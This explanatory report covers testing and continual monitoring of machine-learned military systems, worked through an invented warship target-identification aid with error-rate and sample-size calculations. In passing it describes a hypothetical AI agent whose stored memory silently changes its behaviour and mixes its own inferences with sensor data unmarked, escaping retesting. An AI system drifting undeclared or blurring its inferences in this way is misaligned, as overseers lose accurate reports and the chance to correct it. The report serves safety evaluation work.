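# Testing AI for safety-critical military use by repeated tests, realistic testbeds and comparison with existing systems

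## What testing a safety-critical military AI system has to show

Test and evaluation means gathering evidence about how a system behaves and judging from it whether the system is safe and fit for its purpose. Armed forces do this for ships, aircraft, radars and missiles before relying on them in combat. It has become harder since they began building machine learning into such equipment, because a machine-learned component gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules written by an engineer. A system with at least one such component is called a learning-enabled system. A function is safety-critical if its failure can cause death, serious injury or major loss. Some military uses of AI clearly meet this definition. For example, *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, mentions accounts of basic autonomy guiding drones in Ukraine and of Israel using AI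 for targeting in Gaza.

The term "test and evaluation" covers jobs that different people do. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them. Testing produces data about a system under stated conditions, and evaluation applies judgement to the data against stated criteria. The determination to field, which is the decision to put the system into real use, follows and typically rests with an authority outside the test organisation. It depends on operational need, cost and schedule as well as the evaluators' judgement, so a test result alone, good or bad, does not settle it.

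Testers also distinguish developmental from operational testing. Developmental testing happens while engineers are still designing and building the system, to find faults and check it against its technical specification. Operational testing checks whether ordinary users can carry out their mission with the system. GovInfo's *Title 10*, the official text of the American statute on the armed forces, defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" of whether equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users". A radar can detect the specified target at the specified range on an instrumented test site and still fail operational testing because a tired crew cannot read its display in heavy traffic.

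Traditionally, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a United States Air Force system that fails developmental testing goes back to its engineers, and one that passes moves on to operational testing. If it fails there, it returns to developmental testing. Otherwise, it is cleared for service. The study argues that this process worked well for most Air Force weapons over 70 years but fails for AI, which needs evaluation and retraining for as long as it is in use.

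The decision to field a system depends on using test results to judge how it will perform in use. Testers try one version of the system, under particular conditions and at a sample of points, and score it with particular measures. Richard and colleagues observe that the results support a claim about the fielded system only as far as the version, conditions, sample and measures each match real operations.

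### A ship's identification aid

In an invented example, a warship's radar follows moving objects and shows each one to an operator as a track. The operator decides whether each track is hostile, with help from a rule-based aid. The aid proposes a label using engineers' rules about speed, height, course and whether the aircraft answers an electronic identity request, and the operator accepts or overrules it. The navy wants to replace this aid with a learned aid, which a contractor has trained on old tracks with known identities. The operator, the procedures and the old aid together form the incumbent system, the one that does the job now.

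The new aid can make two kinds of error. It can label a friendly or civilian track hostile (a false positive), and the ship may then fire on an airliner. It can also label a hostile track not hostile (a false negative, or miss), and the ship may then be hit by a missile it had time to stop. Either error causes harm when the operator accepts the wrong label. The operator may catch the error, but may also have come to trust the aid too much to check.

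To score the aid, testers need ground truth, the correct answer for each track. They have it in an exercise because the organisers know who flew which aircraft, but they often lack it on patrol, where a track may turn away and vanish before anyone can identify it.

Suppose the testers run 1,000 exercise tracks through the aid, 50 hostile and 950 not. It misses 5 of the hostile tracks and labels 19 of the others hostile. An error rate is the share of cases in which the output differs from the ground truth, and these counts yield several:

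| Tracks | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 24 | 2.4% |
| 50 hostile | 5 missed | 10% |
| 950 not hostile | 19 labelled hostile | 2% |

The overall figure is the least useful of them. An aid that labelled every track "not hostile" would be right 95% of the time and worthless. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) has a starker case, a terrorism predictor that always answers "no attack" and is 99.99999% accurate. (The department, better known as the Pentagon, has also called itself the Department of War since 2025.)

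Developers can usually reduce misses by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. The same guidebook describes a hypothetical chemical-attack detector whose contractor is paid for catching attacks. The contractor therefore penalises misses heavily in training, which increases false alarms, possibly until no unit can use the detector. Commanders should decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed attack, but a carelessly written contract can fix that trade-off before any commander has seen the system.

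The error rates also have to be interpreted against an operational profile, which is the mix of conditions and inputs that a system meets in use, with their frequencies. In the exercise, 1 track in 20 was hostile. On a peacetime patrol off a busy coast, it might be 1 in 1,000, or 10 in 10,000. Even if the aid's two error rates stayed the same, which is optimistic, it would flag 9 of those 10 hostile tracks and about 200 of the other 9,990. About 96% of its "hostile" labels would then be wrong, compared with 30% in the exercise, because hostile tracks are rarer on patrol.

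### How a learned component differs from programmed software

One of the old aid's rules might label an aircraft hostile if it does not answer, is closing on the ship and flies faster than 400 knots. Testers who have read that rule know that it treats 250 knots and 390 knots the same when the other conditions are equal, so they can test just one speed on each side of 400. Much of established software testing similarly divides inputs into classes that the software should treat alike and concentrates on the edges of those classes.

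The learned aid has no such rule to read. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI, explains that people code the logic of conventional systems by hand, whereas an AI-enabled system derives its logic from patterns in its training data. Training produces a large set of parameters, the numbers that it adjusts. A computer-vision model can have hundreds of millions of them, and no single one has a straightforward meaning. Training also has a random element, and the manual warns testers that several runs on the same data can produce different models.

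A learned model can give different outputs for nearby inputs. The performance of most physical equipment changes smoothly, and engineers know where the exceptions are. For example, an aircraft behaves oddly near the speed of sound, and two-way voice communication gets sharply worse as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. The Department of Defense guidebook says that for most learned models, no theory predicts where such breaks will occur, and they can occur anywhere in the range of inputs. If the learned aid labels a track correctly at 380 and 420 knots, that is weaker evidence about 400 knots than it would be for the old aid. Standard statistical test designs interpolate between test points by assuming the response is continuous, so they tend to make a learned system look more predictable than it is. The guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, and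 searching for the worst cases with tests designed to find failures, using each result to choose the next test.

There is also no full specification to test against, because nobody can write down what a hostile track looks like in every circumstance. Developers instead have labelled examples and an objective function, the numerical score that training is meant to improve. The learning algorithm optimizes only that score, so a model can score very well and still perform badly at sea. CNAS similarly warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. The National Academies consider it certain that deployed models will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in ways that nobody anticipated.

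The contrast between conventional programs and learned models can be overstated. Nobody can test a large conventional program exhaustively either, and some learned models, such as small decision trees, are quite readable. The difference is clearest after a failure. In a conventional program, an engineer can find the faulty rule, correct it and work out what else the correction affects. Engineers usually fix a learned model by training it on more data, which produces a new model that needs testing.

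### Frozen, updated, or changing in service

How long a test result remains valid depends on what changes after the test. People discussing whether a military system "learns" often conflate three different situations.

A frozen model keeps the same parameters between declared updates, but its error rate can still change. If the navy installs the ship's aid in March and doesn't update it, the aid will have the same parameters in November but may make more mistakes. A new kind of civilian drone may have appeared along the coast, or an adversary may have learned to fly like an airliner. Either would be a distribution shift, a difference between the data on which the contractor trained or tested the aid and the data it now receives.

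Developers may also update a model. For example, the contractor might retrain the aid on newer tracks in June and release version 2. The update is announced and dated, so testers know that they need to test the new version. They cannot assume that version 2 is simply an improvement on version 1, because retraining can change parameters throughout the model and may make it worse at something it used to do well. The usual precaution is regression testing, which means rerunning old tests with known results to see whether anything has got worse.

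A system that changes in service is a harder case, because no one announces the change. It may keep learning, for example by adjusting itself whenever an operator overrules it. After six months, the systems on two sister ships would differ from each other and from the one that was tested. A system may also change because it stores memory. Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI agent that maintains a naval task group's picture of the surrounding sea from one watch to the next. It passes on its own inferences along with sensor observations without marking which is which, so the relieving officer cannot tell how far to rely on the picture. The software version has not changed, so nothing prompts a new test. Wiping the memory would restore the tested condition but also remove the capability that the navy wanted.

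In that scenario, a supplier could truthfully say that the model inside the agent was frozen the whole time, even though the system had changed. How often this causes trouble is unknown. The paper's argument is based on the properties of such agents and on published test methods, without any experiments of its own.

The ship's aid is one of the easier systems to test. Its model is frozen except for occasional updates by its developers, and it learned from labelled examples, the kind of learning for which operational test procedures are most mature, according to the Department of Defense manual. The December 2024 version of the manual does not apply to generative AI. Systems that are harder to test are coming anyway. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is to use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options.

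### From evidence to an argument

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in stated conditions. For the ship, the claim might be that on peacetime patrol in one named strait, with one type of radar and one software version, the aid labels no more than 1 in 1,000 civilian aircraft as hostile. The evidence would be scored tracks from trials. The argument would be that the trial results apply to the strait because the radar was the same, the traffic was similar, the software version has not changed since, and the true identity of each aircraft was reliably established.

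The exercise figures above would refute this claim, since 19 false labels in 950 is about twenty times the permitted rate. Even with better figures, the navy might not have a case. If the contractor shipped version 2 after the trials, or the trials included no helicopters but the strait is full of them, the argument connecting the data to the claim has a gap, even though the claim is clear and the data are accurate. Richard and colleagues consider this argument the weak point for AI agents, but it can fail for simpler systems too.

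Three principles of testing and one of design bear on whether such a case holds up:

- Test throughout the system's service life, to find out whether earlier evidence is still true of the system as it now is and the world as it now is.
- Test in conditions that resemble use, to find out whether error rates from the testbed (the controlled setting, physical or simulated, in which testers try the system) will carry over to the mission.
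- Compare the error rate with the incumbent system's on the same task and in the same conditions, to find out whether the replacement would make dangerous errors rarer, a comparison with "comparable legacy items" that American law, in the text on GovInfo, already requires for major programmes where the data exist.
- Add fail-safe design, which takes the system to a safe state (one in which it causes no unacceptable harm) when it detects a fault or leaves its tested limits, to settle what happens when testing cannot show that errors are rare enough.

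## Why one round of testing before deployment is not enough

The case for testing a system throughout its service life is a short argument:

- A test covers a small sample of the cases that the system will meet.
- The result holds for the system that the testers tried, in the conditions in which they tried it.
- In war, the system and the conditions both change.
- The more they have changed since the test, the weaker the result is as a guide to how the system behaves now.

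Test results tend to become less reliable with age because changes to the system and its surroundings accumulate, often without anyone checking for them. A five-year-old test can still be good evidence if neither has changed, but a new enemy jammer can make even last week's test worthless. Testers can calculate how much a small sample limits a test, but they need measurements to learn how much wartime changes raise error rates, and few such measurements are public.

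### What a clean test proves

Suppose the ship's learned aid labels n tracks in a trial and gets every one right. Its true error rate, p, could still be above zero, since an aid that errs occasionally will sometimes get through a trial without erring. If the trials are independent, so that one result has no bearing on the next, the chance of n correct labels in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance shrinks as p grows. Testers can therefore look for the value of p at which a clean trial would happen only 5% of the time:

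(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three: no failures in n independent trials gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n. If the true rate were above the bound, a clean trial would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. (That is not quite the same as a 95% chance that this particular aid is below the bound, which would also depend on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand.)

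*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure as 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n), where c is the confidence level. At 95% confidence, bounding the rate at 10% takes 29 such trials, 1% takes 299 and 0.1% takes 2,995. Drug safety staff use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial because, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains, the absence of a side effect from a trial does not show that the drug never causes it.

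For the ship, then, 300 clean trials bound the error rate at 1%, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000. Suppose each exercise supplies 950 tracks that are not hostile and 50 that are, as in the earlier example. The navy would need this many exercises without a single mistake of the relevant kind:

| Error rate to rule out | Clean trials | Exercises, for false alarms | Exercises, for misses |
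|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 | 60 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 32 | 600 |

Misses are much harder to bound because hostile tracks are scarce. One mistake in n trials raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n, so a claim that needed 3,000 tracks with no mistakes needs about 4,700 with one.

A system that is not good enough can also pass by luck. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls this false certification and calculates how likely it is with public sets of prompts that developers use to test language models for harmful output. A model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would get through one set of 313 prompts without producing any 73% of the time. Seven of the eight sets the paper reviews are large enough to detect a rate of 1 in 100 with 95% reliability, but none is large enough to do so for a rate of 1 in 1,000,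 including the largest, which has 2,100 prompts.

All these figures assume independent trials that follow the operational profile. Exercises easily break this assumption. If six aircraft fly all afternoon in the same weather and generate 300 tracks, the number of independent trials may be closer to 6 than to 300. Evaluations published by AI companies have the same problem. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audited such reports and found that an OpenAI result came from repeated runs of one task, and that a report on Google's Gemini counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts. Neither count can be used in the formula as a number of independent trials. A reported "0%" without the number of trials is even weaker evidence, since rounding may have hidden a few failures.

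Testers may also invalidate the calculation by watching results arrive and stopping when they look good, which raises the chance of a misleading result above 5%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a running upper bound on the probability that the next input will reveal a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. The bound stays valid whenever they stop, but in the basic version the inputs must still be independent draws from a single distribution. The paper also points out that, with no assumptions about that distribution, any bound fixed before seeing the data would have to be 100%, because many rare failures could always remain undiscovered.

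### Two results from 1993 on very reliable software

These difficulties predate machine learning. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli asked how long it would take to show by testing that a program is reliable enough for work such as flying an aircraft. They required the chance of failure during a 10-hour mission to be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait over a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

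Engineers had hoped to save time by extrapolation. A program's failure rate falls as they fix bugs, so they might be able to extend the trend to predict when the rate will be low enough. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on six programs from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. The fitted line reached the required rate after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing, even if the trend held far beyond the data.

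Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year about software that needs ultra-high dependability, and *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites them on the point. A short calculation shows that a failure-free test gives little confidence about periods much longer than the test itself. If the failure rate is constant and the testers start with no view about what it is, a program that has run for t hours without a failure has a t/(t + s) chance of running another s hours without one. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has a 91% chance of completing another 100, a 50% chance of completing another 1,000, and a 9% chance of completing another 10,000.

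Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely in use but that testers can run quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could demonstrate even the one-in-a-billion figure in about 16 months. The ship's aid can also be tested quickly, because a computer can replay recorded tracks much faster than aircraft can fly them, and its requirement is far less strict. At a tenth of a second each, 30,000 tracks would take 50 minutes.

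The navy's main obstacle is therefore getting 30,000 tracks with known identities, independent of one another and in the right mix, rather than computing time. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which works out similar sample sizes for safety-related AI, notes that collecting so many labelled cases usually takes a lot of time, and that the cases testers already have often don't match the mix expected in use. It suggests generating test cases by simulation, but the value of the test then depends on how good the simulation is.

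Butler and Finelli's main calculations also assume that the chance of failure per input stays constant, which is a poor assumption for a system in a war. If that chance varies, testers have to estimate it separately for every point in time that matters, which makes an already impractical task harder.

### What a change in conditions does to an error rate

Suppose the enemy can jam the ship's radar by transmitting radio noise or false signals, and that the learned aid mislabels 1% of clear tracks and 20% of jammed ones. Its overall error rate depends on how many tracks are jammed:

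- 5% jammed: 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%
- 40% jammed: 0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 20% = 8.6%

The aid now mislabels about 86 of every 1,000 tracks, up from about 20. Its parameters are the same and it is no worse on either kind of track; only the operational profile has changed. If the navy had set a 2% limit on mislabeled tracks, the aid would have passed a trial with 5% jamming but exceeded the limit once jamming rose above 5.3%.

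A change in the mix of clear and jammed tracks is easier to handle, because a navy that had measured the error rate for each separately could calculate the 8.6% without another trial. It could not calculate the error rate for a condition it had never tested. If the enemy brings in a new jammer and the aid mislabels half of the tracks under it, the overall error rate with 40% of tracks jammed is 20.6%.

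Measuring each condition separately takes many trials, because the rule of three applies to each subgroup. In a trial of 300 tracks with 5% jamming, only 15 tracks are jammed. If the aid gets all 300 right, the upper bound on its overall error rate is 1%, but the bound for jammed tracks, by the exact formula, is 18%. If the aid does mislabel 18% of jammed tracks and no clear ones, it will mislabel about 7% of all tracks once 40% are jammed, which is seven times the overall bound. That bound applied only to the tested mix, in which few tracks were jammed.

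An opponent also has some control over the mix of conditions. Lohn (2020) remarks in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that an adversary, unlike falling snow, adapts to defeat a machine-learning model. If the enemy notices that the ship misidentifies aircraft under jamming, it has a reason to jam more often, and the aid then spends more time in the conditions it handles worst. Testers who treat the wartime profile as peacetime traffic with some random variation will miss this, even with an enormous sample.

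### How learned models cope with unfamiliar conditions

The 20% in the jamming example is an assumption, and whether real models get that much worse is an empirical question. In 2020 the usual answer was that AI is "brittle", meaning that it works well within certain limits and breaks outside them. Lohn, then at Georgetown University, argued that neither half of this description was clearly true of deep neural networks.

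Lohn compared them with safety integrity levels to judge how well they worked within their limits. A safety integrity level is a grade that an industry gives a function according to how dangerous its failure would be, and it corresponds roughly to a tolerable failure rate. In IEC 61508, a cross-industry standard, the levels for functions used occasionally run from about 1 failure in 10 uses to 1 in 10,000. Aviation grades its software by failures per hour, and its strictest level corresponds to about one failure in a billion hours. Lohn lists radar, missile launch and identification friend or foe (the electronic identity check that the ship relies on) among the functions in the top two aviation grades.

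The best image classifiers of the time gave a wrong first answer for more than 1 in 10 pictures of the same kind as their training data. That error rate met only the lowest of the occasional-use levels. A classifier looking at ten images a second would have needed an accuracy of 99.999997% to fail only once in a thousand hours, which is aviation's lowest numerical level. Lohn acknowledged that these classifiers already beat people at the task, and that a system can be more reliable than its parts if it has redundant components or a person with time to step in.

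Lohn degraded 1,000 photographs in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkness and blocked areas, at ten strengths each, and tested five neural networks on the results. Accuracy mostly declined gradually, although some declines were steeper than others. The networks that performed best under changes in brightness were not the ones that performed best under noise. Published results for Deep Speech 2, a speech-recognition system, were similar. It got 5.2% of words wrong on one set of clear recordings, where people got 5.8% wrong, and 21.6% wrong on recordings with real background noise, where people got 11.8% wrong.

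When performance declines gradually, a test result keeps some of its value under slightly different conditions, so the navy need not discard its March trial because the weather in April is hazier. But the crew may see no obvious moment at which the aid stops working. Lohn's curves are also averages over a thousand pictures, and an average can fall smoothly while the answers for individual pictures flip without warning. His results are therefore compatible with the Pentagon guidebook's warning about sudden breaks between nearby inputs.

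Those networks are now old, and their scores are not evidence about the best current models. More recent work has looked at whether good performance in one kind of difficulty carries over to another. Researchers at Stanford, in a project that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown, funded and summarised, evaluated more than 500 vision models on recognising animal species, classifying cancer in medical images and identifying land use from satellite images. They measured five things:

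- accuracy on familiar data
- accuracy on slightly altered data
- the ability to spot data unlike anything in training
- how well the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy
- resistance to deliberately altered inputs

Almost every change the researchers made to the training improved one of these and left the others about the same. For instance, adding slightly edited copies of the training images helped with altered data but did not clearly improve the detection of unfamiliar data. The main exception was starting from a model already trained on a large general dataset, which raised their combined reliability score by over 10% but slightly reduced accuracy on familiar data.

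For the ship, this means that a good score in fog is weak evidence about performance under jamming, and that the contractor's work on one weakness may not help with the next. The evidence does not show how large the effect is in wartime. Lohn blurred and darkened photographs, and the Stanford group worked with data on animals, tumours and land use. Neither followed a fielded model through months of fighting against people trying to defeat it. Conditions almost certainly shift in war, and the finding that learned models lose accuracy when conditions shift is well supported, but how much and how fast any particular military system will lose accuracy is unknown until someone measures it.

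### Changes to the system that nobody declares

The system can also drift from its tested state. The standard military practice is to fix the configuration, record its version, and retest after any declared change, but this works only if someone declares the change.

Richard and colleagues examined how widely testing depends on conditions like this one. They went through 26 documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mostly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 distinct testing practices. They then asked what each practice takes for granted about the system under test, and arrived at eight assumptions. They argue that AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps with tools and memory, weaken all eight:

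| Established tests assume that | With an AI agent |
|---|---|
| A sample can stand for the whole range of behaviour | New actions arise from combinations of goals and tools |
| Testers know the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which sources to consult |
| The set of connected systems stays the same | New tools and sub-agents can join in service |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step affects the next, so early differences grow |
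| Evidence stays current until someone declares a change | Stored memory alters behaviour with no declared change |
| The objective stays the same | The agent reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | One agent's free-form output becomes another's input |
| A human operator can supervise | Speed and volume can leave too little time to step in |

The rule of three assumes that repeated trials are independent. If an agent's errors are correlated, a series of error-free runs is weaker evidence than the rule suggests.

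The assumption that evidence stays current matters most for a single round of testing. When the naval agent from the earlier example builds up its own inferences, its configuration records still describe an unchanged system. Testers normally schedule regression tests around software releases, so this change does not prompt a new test. Richard and colleagues add that current monitoring methods detect changes in incoming data better than changes in an agent's behaviour, so monitoring may miss the change too.

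Memory is not the only reason test results can go out of date. In another of the paper's scenarios, an ally's system joins a coalition network with its own rules of engagement and chain of authorisation, which makes the certified list of connections out of date. Operators' behaviour can also change. Research on automation reviewed in the paper has found that operators watch a system less closely as it becomes more reliable in routine work, and are then less ready when it fails. This applies to the ship's simple aid as much as to an agent. The crew knew they were in a trial and probably checked the aid's labels, but after six months of correct labels the same crew may accept a wrong one.

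Besides its lack of experiments, the study has two acknowledged limits. It draws on public documents, so classified programmes may already have answers. It also excludes classical machine learning, so most of the table does not describe the ship's aid.

### Would freezing the model solve the problem?

The navy could keep the aid from changing after the trial by fixing its parameters and refusing all updates. The test result would then always apply to the model on board.

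This does rule out the unnoticed deterioration that comes from retraining or from learning in service. It also keeps old measurements usable. The navy, for example, can turn its separate figures for clear and jammed tracks into a forecast of 8.6% only if the model that produced them is still in use.

But the model in the jamming calculation was frozen throughout, and its error rate still rose more than fourfold. Freezing a model fixes only its parameters, and the enemy, the traffic, the radar and the crew can still change. It may even help the enemy, who can keep probing the same model and reuse whatever works. A navy that refuses updates also gives up retraining that might help the aid handle the new jammer.

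An agent with memory is even harder to freeze. Freezing the model still lets the memory change, and freezing the memory too would remove the capability the navy wanted.

Freezing a model controls one cause of change so that testers can look for the others. For a narrow model in a stable setting, this may be most of what is needed. A frozen model that checks photographs of engine blades for cracks in one depot, under the same lamp every day, might need little more than an occasional check, but few systems in combat have such a narrow task and stable setting.

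### Does conventional software have the same problem?

The limits of testing before deployment also apply, to a large extent, to software without AI. Butler, Finelli, Littlewood and Strigini were all writing about ordinary programs, and the rule of three applies whether a system's behaviour was programmed or learned. The ship's old aid, with its rule about aircraft faster than 400 knots, has no learned component, but it would fail badly against an enemy that switched to slow drones. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest safety level, but also recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way. The Pentagon's system-safety standard, which Lohn quotes, calls determining the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best".

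The argument that AI needs continuing tests because finite testing cannot prove it safe applies equally to an autopilot from 1990. But for conventional software, engineers have evidence beyond trials. They review the design, read the code and trace each requirement to the lines that implement it. When slow drones appear, they can find the 400-knot rule and, before any ship has met one, see that the rule will miss them. Lohn describes the difference as one of timing. Designers of conventional software decide how it will respond before it enters service, so reviewers can examine those decisions, but a learned model's response to a new input is only determined during use, after certification.

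A learned model lacks most of that supporting evidence, so the case for it depends more on tests and weakens faster when those tests go out of date. The difference is only one of degree, because people can read a small decision tree but may not be able to follow a very large conventional program.

The learned aid is in one respect easier to test than the software that worried people in 1993. A failure rate of one in a billion is too low to observe, but learned models have error rates more like 2% or 10%, which can be measured with a few hundred labelled tracks, provided that the tracks come from the conditions of interest. The navy therefore needs only a modest trial to find out how the aid performs under a new jammer. But it cannot run that trial until it has recorded some tracks under the jammer or built a good imitation of it, and by then the aid is already in service.

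## Testing that continues through updates and service

Continual testing goes on through a system's updates and service life, and the system's approval can be restricted or withdrawn because of the results. If the ship's learned aid starts to mislabel more tracks in its eighth month at sea, continual testing should reveal the increase, and someone should have to act on it.

People sometimes confuse continued testing with passive monitoring, which only records what a system does. A ship can log every label for years without anyone scoring the logs, or without anyone having the authority to switch the aid off when the scores are bad. Continued testing also differs from continual learning, which changes the system itself. A navy can do either without the other, such as testing a frozen aid every month or letting an aid learn every day with no further tests.

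### The retesting cycle

The cycle starts before the aid goes to sea, when testers record a baseline. They need the error rate in each condition (clear, jammed, foggy), not just overall, along with the mix of tracks in the trial, how often the crew overruled the aid, and the exact versions of the model, the radar software and the display. They should also keep the aid's output for every test track, because later comparisons depend on it. Under the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, a programme's test strategy must include a model card and a data card, which are short documents describing the model's purpose, performance and weaknesses, and where its data came from.

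When the contractor delivers version 2, testers run it on the stored tracks. Suppose version 1 mislabelled 24 of 1,000 tracks and version 2 mislabels 18. The testers compare the results track by track and find that version 2 corrects 16 of the old mistakes but makes 10 new ones. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as favourable as 16 to 10 would occur about one time in six, so the improvement may be luck. The new mistakes may also matter more than the total. If eight of them involve rescue helicopters, the navy has a good reason to hold the update back.

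For systems that keep learning in service, the Department of Defense guidebook of February 2025 calls for regression tests of worst-case as well as average performance. Under the manual, testers must automate regression tests as far as they can, and should also consider what happens when developers compress or convert a model to fit different hardware. The navy should therefore test version 2 on the ship's processor, since good results on the contractor's servers may not hold there.

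Because stored tracks are old, the next step is to run version 2 on the ship alongside version 1. Both versions receive the same radar data, but the crew see only version 1's labels. If the ship follows 1,000 tracks a week and the versions disagree on 3% of them, analysts have 30 tracks to investigate instead of 1,000. The Department of Defense manual calls this kind of comparison differential testing and lists it among the techniques for operational tests.

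Silent running cannot reveal mistakes that both versions make, and there are probably many of these because both were trained on mostly the same data. It also doesn't show how the crew would respond to version 2's labels. It is even less informative for a system that steers a drone, because version 2 would have flown the drone somewhere else and the drone's camera would have recorded different things.

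The navy then gives version 2 to one ship, later to three or four ships in different waters, and only after that to the fleet, which limits how many crews a hidden fault can affect. Version 1 should stay installed, and under the manual, test organisations should support a return to earlier versions or safer modes when a fielded system performs badly. But if the navy bought version 2 because version 1 failed under a new jammer, going back may be more dangerous than continuing to run version 2.

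From then on, testers monitor the inputs (what kinds of tracks reach the aid) and the outcomes (how many labels turn out to be wrong). They should set limits in advance, because otherwise the people who depend on the aid can explain away almost any bad figure. For example, the navy might order a new trial if the error rate appears to exceed 4%, and stop using the aid if it appears to exceed 8%. It could also allow the aid in clear conditions but not under jamming.

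### When to retest

Some events should start a retest without waiting for the error rate to rise:

| Trigger | What may have changed | A useful retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Any label, including ones that used to be right | Regression tests, then silent running |
| New sensor or radar software | The form of the inputs | Known tracks recorded with the new equipment |
| New theatre | The mix of traffic, weather and terrain | A scored sample of local tracks |
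| New enemy tactic | Inputs that the enemy has chosen to cause mistakes | A trial against an imitation of the tactic |
| Elapsed time | Crew habits, worn equipment, changes nobody reported | A repeat of part of the baseline trial |

Elapsed time is on the list because all the other triggers depend on someone noticing a change. An AI agent that builds up memory, as in the scenario Richard and colleagues describe, could drift for months without setting off any of them. There is no standard interval between tests, but it should be shorter where conditions change quickly and where an unnoticed rise in errors would do more harm.

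This testing takes time that a navy at war may not have. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in a January 2026 speech, quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, that moving too slowly on military AI is a greater risk to the United States than imperfect alignment. The argument has some force for updates. If version 1 mislabels half of the tracks under a new jammer, a lightly tested version 2 may still be safer, and the crew has to keep using the worse version during each week of trials.

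But some parts of the cycle are much faster than others. Replaying the stored tracks takes less than an hour, and silent running starts producing disagreements on the first day. The slow parts are the flying trials and the wait for outcomes. A navy that needs version 2 urgently can give it to one ship after the quick tests and do the slow ones while that ship uses it. Urgency is therefore a much better reason to reorder the tests than to skip them.

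### How long it takes to detect a rise in errors

Suppose the aid's error rate was 2% at baseline, and the navy wants to know whether it has risen to 4%. The ship follows many tracks, but the crew and the staff ashore establish the true identity of only about five a week.

Testers can count the mistakes among n tracks of known identity and raise an alarm if there are too many. They want an aid that is still at 2% to set off the alarm only about 5% of the time (a one-sided 5% test), and an aid that has risen to 4% to set it off 80% of the time (80% power). The usual approximation gives

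n = [1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.04 × 0.96)]² / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 390

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the numbers of standard deviations that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. In 390 tracks, the unchanged aid makes about 8 mistakes on average and the worse one about 16, and the testers raise the alarm at 13. At five tracks a week, collecting 390 takes 78 weeks.

Small rises take much longer to detect than large ones:

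| Rise in error rate | Known tracks needed | Time at five a week |
|---|---|---|
| From 2% to 3% | about 1,400 | more than 5 years |
| From 2% to 4% | about 390 | 78 weeks |
| From 2% to 8.6% | about 65 | 13 weeks |

For the last row, the approximation gives 50, which is too low because so few mistakes are expected. An exact count gives about 65. The 8.6% is the error rate from the earlier jamming example. Even a change that large would take the navy about three months to detect if it relied on outcomes alone.

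The aid stays in use during the wait. If the ship follows 1,000 tracks a week, a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4% adds 20 wrong labels a week, or about 1,560 over the 78 weeks. The crew would catch some of them.

Ten ships that pool their results collect 50 known tracks a week and need only about eight weeks. Pooling works well if all ten run the same version and meet similar conditions. If one ship faces a jammer that raises its error rate to 20% while the other nine stay at 2%, the fleet's average is 3.8%, which looks like a modest problem across the fleet instead of a severe one on a single ship. Testers therefore need to look at each ship's figures as well as the average.

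### False alarms from frequent tests

Few commanders would wait 78 weeks for an answer, and a test every month seems like the natural alternative. But if each monthly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing has changed is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

The navy would then withdraw a sound aid about every 20 months, or its officers would learn to ignore the alarm.

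Short tests are also poor at finding real changes. A month supplies about 22 known tracks. If two mistakes raise the alarm, an unchanged aid causes a false alarm in about 7% of months. If the testers require three mistakes, false alarms fall below 1% of months, but an aid whose error rate has doubled sets off the alarm in only about 6%. Each monthly test also leaves out the results from earlier months.

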